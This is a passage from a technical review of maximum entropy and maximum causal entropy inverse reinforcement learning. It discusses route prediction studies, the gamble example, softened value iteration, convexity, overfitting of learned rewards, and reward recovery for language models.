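Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. In distance matched, it beat the fastest-route rule by 6.4 percentage points, but the next best method, which used action-based weights, beat that rule by 5.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences at all, and only about one point came from the way maximum entropy spreads probability over paths.

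The gap in log probability looks larger. If the logarithms are natural, maximum entropy gave the drivers' actual routes a typical probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action-based model. Whether this result applies to new trips is unclear, because the paper describes the paths used as training data in its text but as withheld data in the table's caption. If the text is right, the figures show only how well the models fit the trips they were trained on.

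The restriction to reasonably good paths could matter here too, because when fewer paths share the probability, each gets more. The paper doesn't say whether the restriction also applied when the researchers scored the models. If it did, some of the gap may come from excluding poor routes in advance.

The learned weights are at least easy to interpret. The researchers converted them to seconds by assuming that drivers travel at 65 miles per hour on interstates. Each road segment then added a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds to the penalties for distance and turns, which disfavours routes made up of many short roads.

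In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues used the same drivers but added features for traffic, accidents, closures and time of day, and one for each road segment. The model matched 82.6% of the distance, and 61.0% of trips were at least 90% matched. The researchers also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so these results don't isolate the effect of the new features. On a separate task, predicting the driver's choice at 55,725 intersections, the model was right 91.0% of the time without the traffic and time features and 93.2% with them. The best model based on the frequencies of past turns was right 86.2% of the time.

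A distribution over paths can also help predict a driver's destination. For each possible destination, we divide the Z from the driver's current position by the Z from the start of the trip, then multiply by the destination's prior probability. A driver who sets off west is unlikely to be heading east, because the remaining paths to an eastern destination have become much worse. After 10% of a trip, the average error was 6.7 kilometres, compared with 7.7 for the best other method. After 60%, a method that assumes drivers take efficient routes did slightly better, with an error of 4.5 kilometres against 4.7.

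### The same contest at Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares the same approaches on a much larger scale, using trips from people who were following navigation on their phones. The table shows the share of trips each method predicted exactly in a group of metropolitan areas, when the reward was a weighted sum of features as in Pittsburgh:

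| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Action-based | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 49.1% |

Margin planning again did worse than the two probabilistic methods, which supports Ziebart and colleagues' view that it works poorly when behaviour is inconsistent. But maximum entropy no longer outperformed the action-based model, and its log loss for driving was higher (4.44 against 3.93). With the most flexible rewards, which included a neural network, maximum entropy was slightly ahead for driving (50.1% against 49.9%) and slightly behind for two-wheelers (54.9% against 55.5%). Label bias is a flaw in the action-based model, but correcting it made little difference to the predictions in these cities.

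The Google researchers also show that the three methods are closely related. In their method, the driver chooses at random for a set number of steps and then follows the best path. This is essentially margin planning with no random steps, the action-based model with one, and maximum entropy with no limit. Intermediate numbers of steps did best, but only slightly. With the simple rewards, their method predicted 45.5% of driving trips exactly, 0.3 percentage points more than maximum entropy.

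## Maximum causal entropy: when the world is uncertain

In the road networks of the taxi studies, a given turn always led to the same place. Many other actions have uncertain results, as when a gust pushes a helicopter off course. The 2008 method handles these cases with an approximation that is biased towards risky actions. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced it with a method that maximises the uncertainty in the agent's choices and leaves out the uncertainty in the world.

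### A sure reward or a gamble

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or gamble on a reward of 3 that comes with probability 0.25 and is otherwise 0. The gamble is worth 0.75 on average, so the sure reward is better. In the 2008 approximation, the weight of a path is exp(reward) multiplied by the probability of the random outcomes along it. There are three paths:

- Taking the sure reward has weight e¹ = 2.718.
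- Gambling and winning has weight 0.25 × e³ = 5.021.
- Gambling and losing has weight 0.75 × e⁰ = 0.75.

The two gambling paths have a combined weight of 5.771 out of a total of 8.490, so the model predicts that the agent gambles with probability 0.68. The model weights an action by the average of exp(reward), which magnifies the prize. The 2010 method instead uses the exponential of the average reward, so the gamble has weight e^0.75 = 2.117 against 2.718 for the sure reward, and the agent gambles with probability 0.44.

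The 2008 approximation also gets the odds of winning wrong. Enjoying gambling doesn't make people win more often. But winning has 5.021 of the total weight of 5.771 for gambling, so the model implies that 87% of gambles succeed.

Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the probability into the exponent. Since 0.25 × e³ = exp(3 − log 4), the model treats the agent as if it could guarantee a win by giving up log 4, or 1.386, of the reward. That leaves 1.614, which is more than the sure reward. In their own example, a safe route always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a reward of −100. Without discounting, the 2008 formula gives the shortcut a probability of one third, because the disaster adds almost nothing to the sum of exponentials. The 2010 method gives it a probability of less than one in 10²¹. Gleave and Toyer point out that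 with strong enough discounting, the older model would give the shortcut a higher probability than the safe route, since the safe route takes longer.

Ziebart and colleagues had arrived at the formula by imagining that the random result of every possible action is fixed in advance. The world is then deterministic and the ordinary path formula applies, with a separate Z for each set of results. Averaging over all the sets is usually too hard to compute, so they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set. The second assumption fails badly in the gamble, where Z is 22.8 if the draw wins and 3.7 if it doesn't.

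### Three kinds of entropy

The entropy of a whole path is the uncertainty in the agent's actions plus the uncertainty in how the world responds. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with unpredictable results. The gamble's result has an entropy of 0.562 nats. If we knew nothing about the agent's rewards and maximised path entropy, we would predict gambling with probability 0.64 instead of 0.5, purely because the gamble is random.

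Causal entropy counts only the first part. It is the sum, over all time steps, of the entropy of each action given what the agent has seen and done by then:

H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Here Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t. The double bar distinguishes causal entropy from conditional entropy, H(A|S), which conditions every action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. In the gamble, a final reward of 3 or 0 means the agent gambled, and a reward of 1 means it did not. The conditional entropy of the choice is therefore zero, however uncertain the choice was beforehand. Extra information cannot raise entropy on average, so causal entropy is always at least as high as conditional entropy.

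Maximising conditional entropy also allows choices that depend on the future. Suppose the draw takes place whether or not the agent gambles, and the agent sees the result only afterwards. A model that conditions on the draw has the agent gamble 88% of the time when the draw is a winning one and 27% of the time when it isn't. No real agent could do this without knowing the result. The table compares the methods, using the same rewards throughout:

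| Method | Probability of gambling | Share of gambles that win |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 approximation | 0.68 | 87% |
| Path entropy with the true odds | 0.58 | 25% |
| Conditional entropy, given the draw | 0.42 | 52% |
| Causal entropy | 0.44 | 25% |

If each action has only one possible result, the world adds no entropy, and maximising causal entropy gives the same answer as maximising path entropy. This problem therefore does not affect the Pittsburgh results.

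Snoswell and colleagues found that the 2008 formula exactly solves a different problem. Among the distributions over paths that match the feature counts, it gives the one with the lowest relative entropy to the paths the world's own dynamics would produce if the agent had no preference between actions. But the minimisation can change the odds of random events as well as the agent's choices, which is why it gives 87% wins. If we allow only distributions that keep the true odds, the transition probabilities cancel and the relative entropy reduces to minus the causal entropy. So both methods minimise the same quantity, but only the causal one is restricted to distributions an agent could actually produce.

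The older formula is still in use. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) gives it as the distribution of paths for an agent that maximises reward plus the entropy of its actions. In general, this is correct only if actions have predictable results. Gleave and Toyer note that two well-known methods for large problems, guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, also assume a deterministic world for some or all of their theory.

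### Deriving the policy

The 2010 problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy, provided that its expected feature counts equal the observed average counts f̃ and its action probabilities sum to 1 in every situation. The probabilities of the world's responses to each action are given. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes this as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one.

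As with the die, we add a multiplier θ for each feature constraint. If features belong to single steps and the next state depends only on the current state and action, the multipliers again act as reward weights, with r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a). For fixed weights, the problem is then to find the policy π that maximises the expected total of

r(s,a) − log π(a|s)

over all steps. The second term is the surprise of the action, so the agent receives its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

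We can solve this backward from the last step. Let V(s) be the highest expected total obtainable from state s onward, and let Q(s,a) be the total from taking action a there and choosing in the best way afterwards. Then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the last step there is no next state, so Q is just the reward. In state s, the action probabilities must maximise Σ π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]. We can rewrite this sum as

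log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) − D(π‖π*), where π*(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and relative entropy is never negative. The best choice is therefore π = π*, and the maximum is

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

which is called the log-sum-exp of the action values. The policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). With a time limit, Q and V also depend on the number of steps left. If later rewards count for less, the discount factor multiplies V(s′), and the same equations have a unique solution even without a time limit.

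A computer finds the weights as in the deterministic case, except that this recursion replaces the backward pass and the forward pass includes the transition probabilities.

### Softened planning

Replacing the log-sum-exp by the maximum gives

V(s) = max Q(s,a)

with the equation for Q unchanged. This is value iteration, the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy, which Richard Bellman published in 1957. The causal method is therefore ordinary planning with a softened maximum. The log-sum-exp of n action values is at least the largest of them and at most log n above it. If the differences between actions are large, the two are nearly equal and the agent almost always takes the best action.

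The small road network used earlier shows the difference. A driver at A can take a two-mile road straight to B, or a one-mile road to a junction J, where roads of one and two miles lead on to B. The weight is −1 per mile. Suppose that roadworks now close the shorter road from J half the time, and the driver finds out only on reaching J. If the road is open, V(J) = log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = −0.687. If it is closed, V(J) = −2. At A, the two action values are

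Q(road to J) = −1 + 0.5 × (−0.687) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2.343

Q(direct road) = −2

The driver takes the road to J with probability 0.415, down from 0.578 when the shorter road is always open. In ordinary value iteration, V(J) is −1 if the shorter road is open, so the road to J is worth −2.5 and an optimal driver always goes direct.

The 2008 approximation gives the road to J a probability of 0.465. Its backward pass computes Z, which equals exp(V) in a deterministic world, and averages Z over the random outcomes before taking the logarithm, whereas the causal recursion takes the logarithm first. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so for the same future values, the 2008 approximation gives an uncertain outcome a value at least as high as the causal recursion does, and usually higher.

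Like the action-based model in the taxi study, the causal policy is Boltzmann-rational, meaning the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value. The name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the probabilities of a gas's energy states has the same form. Many versions divide the values by a temperature, σ. In the choice between 1 and the gamble, the agent gambles 44% of the time if σ is 1, about 8% if σ is 0.1, and almost half the time if σ is 10. Ziebart and colleagues need no separate σ, because multiplying all the weights by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

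The two models define "value" differently when more choices follow. The action-based model assumes that all later choices are optimal, while Q in the causal model accounts for the fact that they are also random.

Economists already had the same equations. Rawat and Rust trace them to models that Rust developed in the 1980s, in which each action carries an extra, hidden reward that only the agent sees. If these hidden rewards are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, an agent who always takes the best action appears to an observer to follow the causal policy. For instance, the agent takes the gamble whenever its hidden reward is at least 0.25 higher than that of the sure option, which happens 44% of the time. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about entropy itself. The economic version doesn't require them to, but it depends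 on the assumed distribution of the hidden rewards. Neither version establishes whether people behave as it describes.

### Predicting one action at a time

The worst-case result for log loss extends to sequences. Suppose a forecaster predicts an agent's actions one at a time, seeing each new state before making the next prediction. The forecaster knows how the world responds to actions and knows the agent's expected feature counts, but not the agent's policy. Ziebart and colleagues prove that predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the largest expected log loss over all policies the agent could have with those feature counts. Ziebart gives this guarantee as a main motivation for the method in his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010).

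The recursion shows why. The log loss for an action is

−log π(a|s) = V(s) − r(s,a) − Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

When we add this up over a path and average over all paths, the expected V of each next state cancels the V at the start of the following step. This leaves the expected V of the starting state minus the expected total reward, θ·f̃. Both terms are the same for every policy that matches the feature counts, so the forecaster's expected loss doesn't depend on which of these policies the agent follows. The rest of the argument is the same as for the die.

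The terms cancel only if the forecaster has the right transition probabilities. If a road closes more often than the forecaster thinks, they don't cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with the right probabilities, the terms generally don't cancel in the 2008 formula, because it takes the logarithm after averaging. Ziebart and colleagues note that maximising joint or conditional entropy and then averaging over future states gives no such guarantee.

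Some policy must also be able to match the observed feature counts, and luck can make this impossible. Suppose the only feature is the reward received, and we watch someone take the gamble four times. About 26% of the time they will win at least twice, for an average reward of 1.5 or more. No policy has an expected reward above 1, so none can match that average. We can avoid this problem by counting each gamble at its expected reward of 0.75, whether it won or lost. The theorem as stated also assumes that the solution gives every action some positive probability, which excludes a person who always gambles. Ziebart and colleagues say that allowing a small tolerance in the constraints deals with such cases. The same tolerance could allow for errors from observing only a few choices.

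### Is the problem convex?

A problem is convex if the average of any two allowed solutions is also allowed and the quantity to be minimised (here, minus the entropy) curves upward. Any local optimum of a convex problem is also a global one. Gleave and Toyer write that the causal entropy problem "is not convex in general", while Ziebart and colleagues treat it as convex. Both are right because they write the problem in terms of different variables.

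Gleave and Toyer use the policy's probabilities at each step. Suppose an agent goes right with probability x at a first junction and, if it did, goes right again with probability y at a second. The only constraint is that it goes right twice on half of its trips, so xy = 0.5. The policies x = 1, y = 0.5 and x = 0.5, y = 1 both satisfy this constraint, but their average, x = y = 0.75, does not, because it gives xy = 0.5625. The constraint isn't convex because it multiplies probabilities from different steps. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) likewise identifies the feature constraint as the part that isn't convex in the policy.

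Ziebart and colleagues use the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, given the states revealed along the way. The constraint then fixes the probability of going right twice at 0.5. Averaging the two policies now means averaging the probabilities of their sequences, as if the agent tossed a coin before each trip to decide which policy to use. The averaged policy goes right with probability 0.75 at the first junction and two thirds at the second. It satisfies the constraint and, in this example, has the highest causal entropy of any policy that does.

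Recent work often uses a more compact set of variables, the expected frequency of each pair of state and action. Dividing a pair's frequency by the frequency of its state recovers the policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this kind of structure hidden convexity, meaning that a problem that looks non-convex becomes convex after an invertible change of variables. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) applies the change of variables to agents in a large population who respond to the population's overall behaviour. The disagreement therefore has no practical consequence for a single agent in a known world, because a search for the weights can't get stuck at a false optimum there.

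### Helicopters, pursuers and mechanics

Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal method in three simulations. The first task was learning to hover a helicopter. The simulator's next state was a weighted sum of the current state and the controls, plus random noise, and the cost was a quadratic function of the state and the controls. The researchers recorded five 100-step demonstrations by an optimal controller with noise added to its actions. They then learned costs from the demonstrations with the causal method and with maximum margin planning, computed the optimal controller for each set of costs, and scored both controllers on the true costs.

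The controller from margin planning performed poorly because no set of costs made the noisy demonstrations optimal. The controller from the causal method did better than the demonstrations. In this setting, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the demonstrator, provided the learned policy matches the demonstrator's expected squares and products of the state and control variables. The policy then has the same expected cost as the demonstrator, whatever the true quadratic costs are. It consists of the optimal controller for the learned costs plus random variation in the controls, and removing that variation can't raise the cost. There is no such guarantee for drivers choosing between routes. The test also favoured the method, because the demonstrator's errors were random noise around optimal behaviour.

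The second test used three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others, with a strength between −1 and 1. When an agent tried to move, it succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. The agents took turns, and play continued after one caught another. Even this simple game produced some elaborate behaviour. For example, an agent fleeing a pursuer sometimes helped it corner a third agent that the pursuer liked more.

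The researchers drew six sets of preferences and movement probabilities at random. For each set, they generated five paths of 40 steps for training and one for testing. The agents followed optimal policies but varied at random in how far ahead they planned, so neither model described them exactly. The causal model predicted the agents' actions consistently better than a model that averages exponentials in the same way as the 2008 approximation. When an agent's moves succeed only a fifth of the time, the older model treats success as something the agent can choose at a penalty of log 5, or about 1.609, which describes a slow pursuer poorly.

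This comparison is better evidence for causal entropy than the helicopter test, because the two models differ mainly in how they treat chance. But it produced only 18 results, one for each agent in each of six settings, and each setting had only one test path. Learning several agents' preferences together also makes the problem non-convex again, because the feature counts depend on products of the agents' policies. The researchers improved one agent's policy at a time and accepted that the result might not be the best possible.

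In the third test, a simulated mechanic had to find out why an engine wouldn't start. The mechanic could test or replace parts, and each action had a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a time requirement. The mechanic never sees the full state of the car, so the method conditions each action on the observations so far. The method predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on the frequencies of past actions, even with a tenth of the training data. The frequency model ignores the mechanic's aims, so this result shows the value of modelling them but gives little evidence about which entropy to maximise.

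## Does entropy keep a learned reward from overfitting?

Researchers often describe MaxEnt IRL as if it kept the reward itself simple or uncertain. Snoswell and colleagues present it as a way to find a "most non-committal reward function". *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes it as leaving as much uncertainty about the reward as possible. In *Learning from Failures* (2025), Patel, Bou and colleagues equate higher entropy with simpler explanations.

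Ziebart's method maximises the entropy of the behaviour and fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood. Nothing in the procedure limits how many features the reward has or how large its weights become.

Patel and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared weights from the log likelihood, and they credit this penalty, not the entropy, with preventing overfitting. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also separates the two, writing the problem with an entropy term for the policy and another term for regularisation.

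### A weight for every road

Suppose four roads, one, two, three and four miles long, lead from a junction to a driver's destination. The driver cares only about distance, with a weight of −0.5 per mile, and so chooses the roads with probabilities 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. In ten observed trips, the driver takes them five, two, three and zero times.

If distance is the only feature, the estimated weight is −0.62 per mile, and the longest road gets a probability of 0.079. If each road has its own feature instead, like the faces of the die in the ten throws without a six, only one distribution matches the sample (0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0), so maximising entropy has no effect.

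The learned reward is now 0.405 higher for the three-mile road than for the two-mile road, and minus infinity for the four-mile road. Both results are due to chance in a small sample. In about 34% of ten-trip samples, this driver would never take the four-mile road.

An ℓ1 penalty on the weights, which is equivalent to loosening the constraints, fixes most of this. With a margin of 0.05 on each average, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. The two middle roads both have a weight of zero, so the false preference between them disappears. The table gives the average log loss in nats:

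| Reward | Ten observed trips | New trips |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per road | 1.030 | infinite |
| One weight per road, with ℓ1 penalty | 1.092 | 1.282 |
| One weight for distance | 1.181 | 1.252 |

The best possible loss on new trips is 1.245. All three models maximise entropy, and they differ only in what limits the reward.

The same thing happens across a road network. If every turn at every junction has its own feature, the method copies how often the driver made each turn. It then gives no help in parts of town the driver never visited, even though predicting choices in such places was a main reason for learning a reward.

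### Safeguards in the taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues knew that they had only sample averages, not the drivers' true averages. They pointed out that Hoeffding's inequality limits the errors, and that the bound depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. By their account, margin-based and action-based models rely on techniques that scale linearly with that number.

The Pittsburgh study had about 1,850 training trips. If we scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1, there is at least a 95% chance that all 22 feature averages are within 0.043 of their true values. With 900,000 features, one for every possible turn in the network, the margin would be only 0.069. These margins assume that the trips are independent, but 25 drivers made all of them, so the real errors are probably larger.

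A bound on the averages doesn't keep the reward from overfitting unless the weights are also small, because the generalisation gap depends on their size too. In the four-road example, the error for the longest road is only about 0.1, but its weight is infinite.

To limit overfitting, Ziebart and colleagues relied on the method they used to search for the reward weights. Ordinary gradient methods add a step to each weight, whereas their exponentiated gradient method multiplies each weight by the exponential of a step. If the same evidence doubles a weight of 0.01 and a weight of 1, the first grows by 0.01 and the second by 1. The weights of features with weak or inconsistent evidence therefore tend to stay near zero, much as they do under an ℓ1 penalty. But if the best weights are unique, a search that runs until the expected feature counts exactly match the observed ones should end at the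 same weights as any other search, and the protection then depends on stopping early.

The taxi study could hardly have revealed overfitting, even without safeguards against it, because it had about 84 training trips for each weight. By a standard large-sample approximation, maximum likelihood with k weights and m observations has a generalisation gap of about k/m nats. Here that is 0.012 nats per trip, much smaller than the difference of 1.06 between the maximum entropy and action-based models.

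In *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) trained ordinary MaxEnt IRL on 80% of 1,832 taxi trips in Borlänge, Sweden, and tested it on the rest. The total log probability was −2,074.3 on the training trips and −566.4 on the test trips, which is a loss of about 1.42 nats per training trip and 1.55 per test trip.

They compared this with a version that also learns how random drivers are in different places. It multiplies the entropy bonus in each state s by a weight μ(s), which can depend on the state's features. This weight acts as a temperature, so drivers are more predictable where it is small. This version had a loss of 1.36 nats on training trips and 1.43 on test trips. It matched 67.1% of trips to at least 90%, compared with 63.5% for the version without the weight.

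Predictions on new trips improved when the entropy bonus was fitted to the data. If a fixed bonus were what prevented overfitting, we might expect them to get worse. The figures come from a single split of the data, so the smaller gap could be due to chance, but they suggest that the amount of entropy is another quantity to estimate.

### Rewards from neural networks

A reward built from hand-picked features is limited to a weighted sum of them. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the sum with a neural network. The method compares the number of times the demonstrator visited each state with the number of visits expected under the model. It then adjusts the network to raise the reward of states with too few expected visits and lower that of states with too many.

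Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum entropy justification, which rests on matching features, no longer applies when the reward isn't a weighted sum of features, although the method still seems to work well in practice. Without that justification, the method is maximum likelihood with a particular model of behaviour. A network flexible enough to set every state's reward separately could reproduce the observed visits, including patterns due to chance, just as the model with one weight per road does.

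Wulfmeier and colleagues limited the network with weight decay, a penalty that pulls its weights towards zero. They tested the network on Objectworld, a simulated 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward depends on the distance to objects of two colours, and any other colours are distractors. The demonstrator took random actions 30% of the time. The researchers then applied the learned reward to newly generated maps to check for overfitting.

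The network did much better than ordinary MaxEnt IRL, whose weighted sum of features could not represent the true reward. But it needed more demonstrations than a method based on Gaussian processes, which assume that similar features have similar rewards. It also overfitted slightly more than that method as the researchers added distractor colours. They attributed the overfitting to the network's spare capacity and suggested more regularisation, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

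A stronger assumption about the reward isn't always safer. In another test, the reward was positive if exactly four of nine neighbouring cells were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. The network learned this pattern, but Gaussian processes gave wrong rewards for combinations of cells that the demonstrations hadn't covered, because similar combinations could have opposite rewards.

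Planning over a whole map at every step is too slow for many robots. In 2016, Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced guided cost learning, which instead estimates the sum over paths from a sample. They regularized the cost network with penalties favouring costs that change steadily along a path and fall as a demonstration proceeds.

### Rewards that fit one environment

Adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, while the learner adjusts its policy to fool the classifier. The classifier contains a reward of the form

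f(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The terms in h are the cancelling additions that never change the best policy in a fixed environment. Giving them a separate function helps keep them out of r, especially if r depends only on the state. If r can also depend on the action, it can absorb facts about the training environment, such as which way to turn at a particular wall.

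Bui and colleagues tested both forms in environments that changed after training. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of its two front legs. In the other, a wall in a maze moved. The learner kept the reward but worked out a new policy. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better, and includes a related method that imitates the demonstrator without learning a separate reward:

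| Method | Disabled robot | Changed maze |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on state and action | −15.79 | −28.75 |
| Reward depends on state only | 111.71 | −8.87 |
| Imitation without a separate reward | 1.31 | −24.37 |

The first two methods use the same entropy bonus, so the large difference between them comes from restricting the reward. More demonstrations in the old maze would not have solved the problem, because the reward had overfit to the maze itself rather than to chance features of a sample.

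The form of the entropy bonus also affected the results. When the researchers let the bonus vary between states, the state-only reward scored 298.09 with the disabled robot. With the same change, the imitation method's score in the maze rose to −7.40, slightly better than any of the learned rewards, so a good reward is not the only way to cope with a new environment.

One remedy is to collect evidence from several environments. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) first choose environments that rule out different candidate rewards, then ask for low-effort feedback within them. With the same amount of feedback, the rewards they learned did better in held-out environments than rewards learned from feedback spread uniformly.

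### Eighteen museum visitors

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the MaxEnt objective and varies only the form of the reward. It uses the paths of 26 visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, with 18 for training, four for validation and four for testing. The features are the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates.

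One reward was a neural network with 1,601 parameters. The others had 15, including the usual weighted sum and a reward that falls with the distance between a place's features and a single learned point. The researchers measured this distance in ordinary space or in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with radius. They then simulated ten visits from each test visitor's starting point and measured how far the simulated visitors were from the real one.

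A hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters gave the smallest errors. With only 18 training paths, a model that small could be expected to beat a network with 1,601 parameters. The weighted sum also had 15 parameters but did worse, so the form of the reward mattered as well as the number of parameters. Four test visitors are too few to settle the ranking, but the hyperbolic rewards also did best on four new maps in Objectworld, where the researchers repeated each test 16 times.

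### Rewards recovered from language models

Patel and colleagues come close to comparing IRL with and without entropy. They trained a small language model, Pythia-410M, to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from 20,000 pairs of responses. Each pair had one response from the original model and one from the retrained model, and they treated the retrained model's response as the preferred one.

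The margin version of their method penalises the reward unless the preferred response scores at least 0.8 higher. The entropy version models a choice between the two responses. If the preferred one scores higher by Δ, its probability is exp(Δ)/(exp(Δ) + 1). Both versions used the same kind of small neural network and stopped training early. The table compares them on test data:

| | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
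|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |

F1 and AUC measure how well the reward classifies responses, so higher is better. STARC measures how far the learned reward is from the true one after adjusting for scale and shift, so lower is better. The entropy version did slightly better on F1 and slightly worse on AUC and STARC. These results give no sign that entropy makes a learned reward generalise better.

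The entropy version also particularly needs regularisation. If some reward ranks the preferred response higher in every training pair, doubling that reward always lowers the loss. Its scale would grow without limit unless a penalty or early stopping prevented it.

Patel and colleagues also added a second component to the reward, trained with an ℓ2 penalty and only on pairs that the model ranked wrongly or nearly tied. On 1,000 examples from the training data, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 91.3%. On 10,000 comments from a separate collection, it rose from 77.0% to 82.5%. The extended reward therefore lost more accuracy on the new data than the original reward did (8.8 percentage points against 6.3). Some of the loss probably comes from the change from model-written text to online comments.

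The researchers then used the recovered rewards to retrain a language model. The retrained model produced toxic text about 9% of the time with a standard IRL reward, 6% with an extended one and 4% with the original reward. But the recovered reward with the best F1 and AUC had a STARC distance of 0.822, further from the true reward than the ordinary entropy version. The paper's text describes it as the closest, which contradicts the paper's table. A reward can therefore classify new examples better while matching the original less closely.

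Some recent methods allow a reward as detailed as the language model. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning a model on example texts is equivalent to a form of IRL. The log probability of each token (a word or part of a word) is then its reward plus terms that cancel when summed over the whole text. If the model has memorised accidental details of its examples, a reward computed this way will contain them too. *IR³* (2026) also starts from model probabilities, using the log ratio of a retrained model's to the original's, but it trains a separate network to estimate the reward.

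*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as computer code. People can read the code, which makes odd rewards easier to spot, but it can also grow long enough to list special cases.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also gives a sample bound on the error in the learned reward. The learner first estimates the demonstrator's policy with an ordinary classifier, then estimates the value of each action and works back to the reward. Many rewards fit the same policy, so a further condition, such as a known reward for one action, is needed to select one. The bound has separate terms for errors in the policy and in the action values, so if the classifier overfits the demonstrations, its errors carry over into the reward.

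### Room for mistakes

Entropy can still help when demonstrations contain mistakes. Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy bonus lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes, so any set of demonstrations has positive probability. A method that assumed every action was optimal would have to find a reward that justified the mistakes.

Suppose a commuter can choose between routes that take 10, 14 and 60 minutes. On 99 days out of 100 the commuter takes the quickest, and on the other day misses a turning and takes the 14-minute route. If every trip was optimal, these two routes must be equally good. With travel time as the only feature, its weight must then be zero, which makes the 60-minute route just as good. With more features, the reward could include a liking for the shops on the 14-minute route that exactly offsets the extra four minutes. MaxEnt IRL can fit the same trips using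 travel time alone, because a weight of −1.15 per minute gives the 14-minute route a probability of 1%.

This prevents one kind of overfitting, in which a single mistake looks like a preference. Maximum margin planning can prevent it too, because it allows violations of its constraints but penalizes them. If the commuter had made no mistakes, the maximum likelihood weight would have no finite value, so a penalty on the weight would still be needed.

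A larger mistake distorts the learned weight more. If the one bad trip had taken 60 minutes, the average delay would be half a minute per trip instead of 0.04 minutes, and the weight would shrink to −0.49. The model would then give the 14-minute route a probability of one in eight, although the commuter never took it. It would give the 60-minute route, which the commuter did take, a probability of about 2 in 100 billion. An ℓ1 penalty would worsen the overestimate for the 14-minute route, because it pushes the weight closer to zero.

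## Can simplicity settle what an agent wants?

Maximum entropy determines which distribution over a driver's routes to adopt, but not what the driver wants, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity remains even if we know how the driver turns a reward into decisions, though evidence from other environments can remove most of it. If we don't know this, the ambiguity is much worse, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a preference for simplicity doesn't remove it.

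### Rewards that lead to the same policy

The cancelling additions that leave a driver's ranking of routes unchanged are known as potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Two rewards differ by potential shaping if, for every step from a state s to a state s′,

R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose somebody is either at home or in town each day and chooses where to spend the next day. The discount factor is 0.5, and the potential is 0 for home and 2 for town. Shaping then turns a liking for town into a liking for the journey there:

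| Step | Likes being in town | Shaping adds | Likes going to town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home to town | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Town to town | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Town to home | 1 | −2 | −1 |

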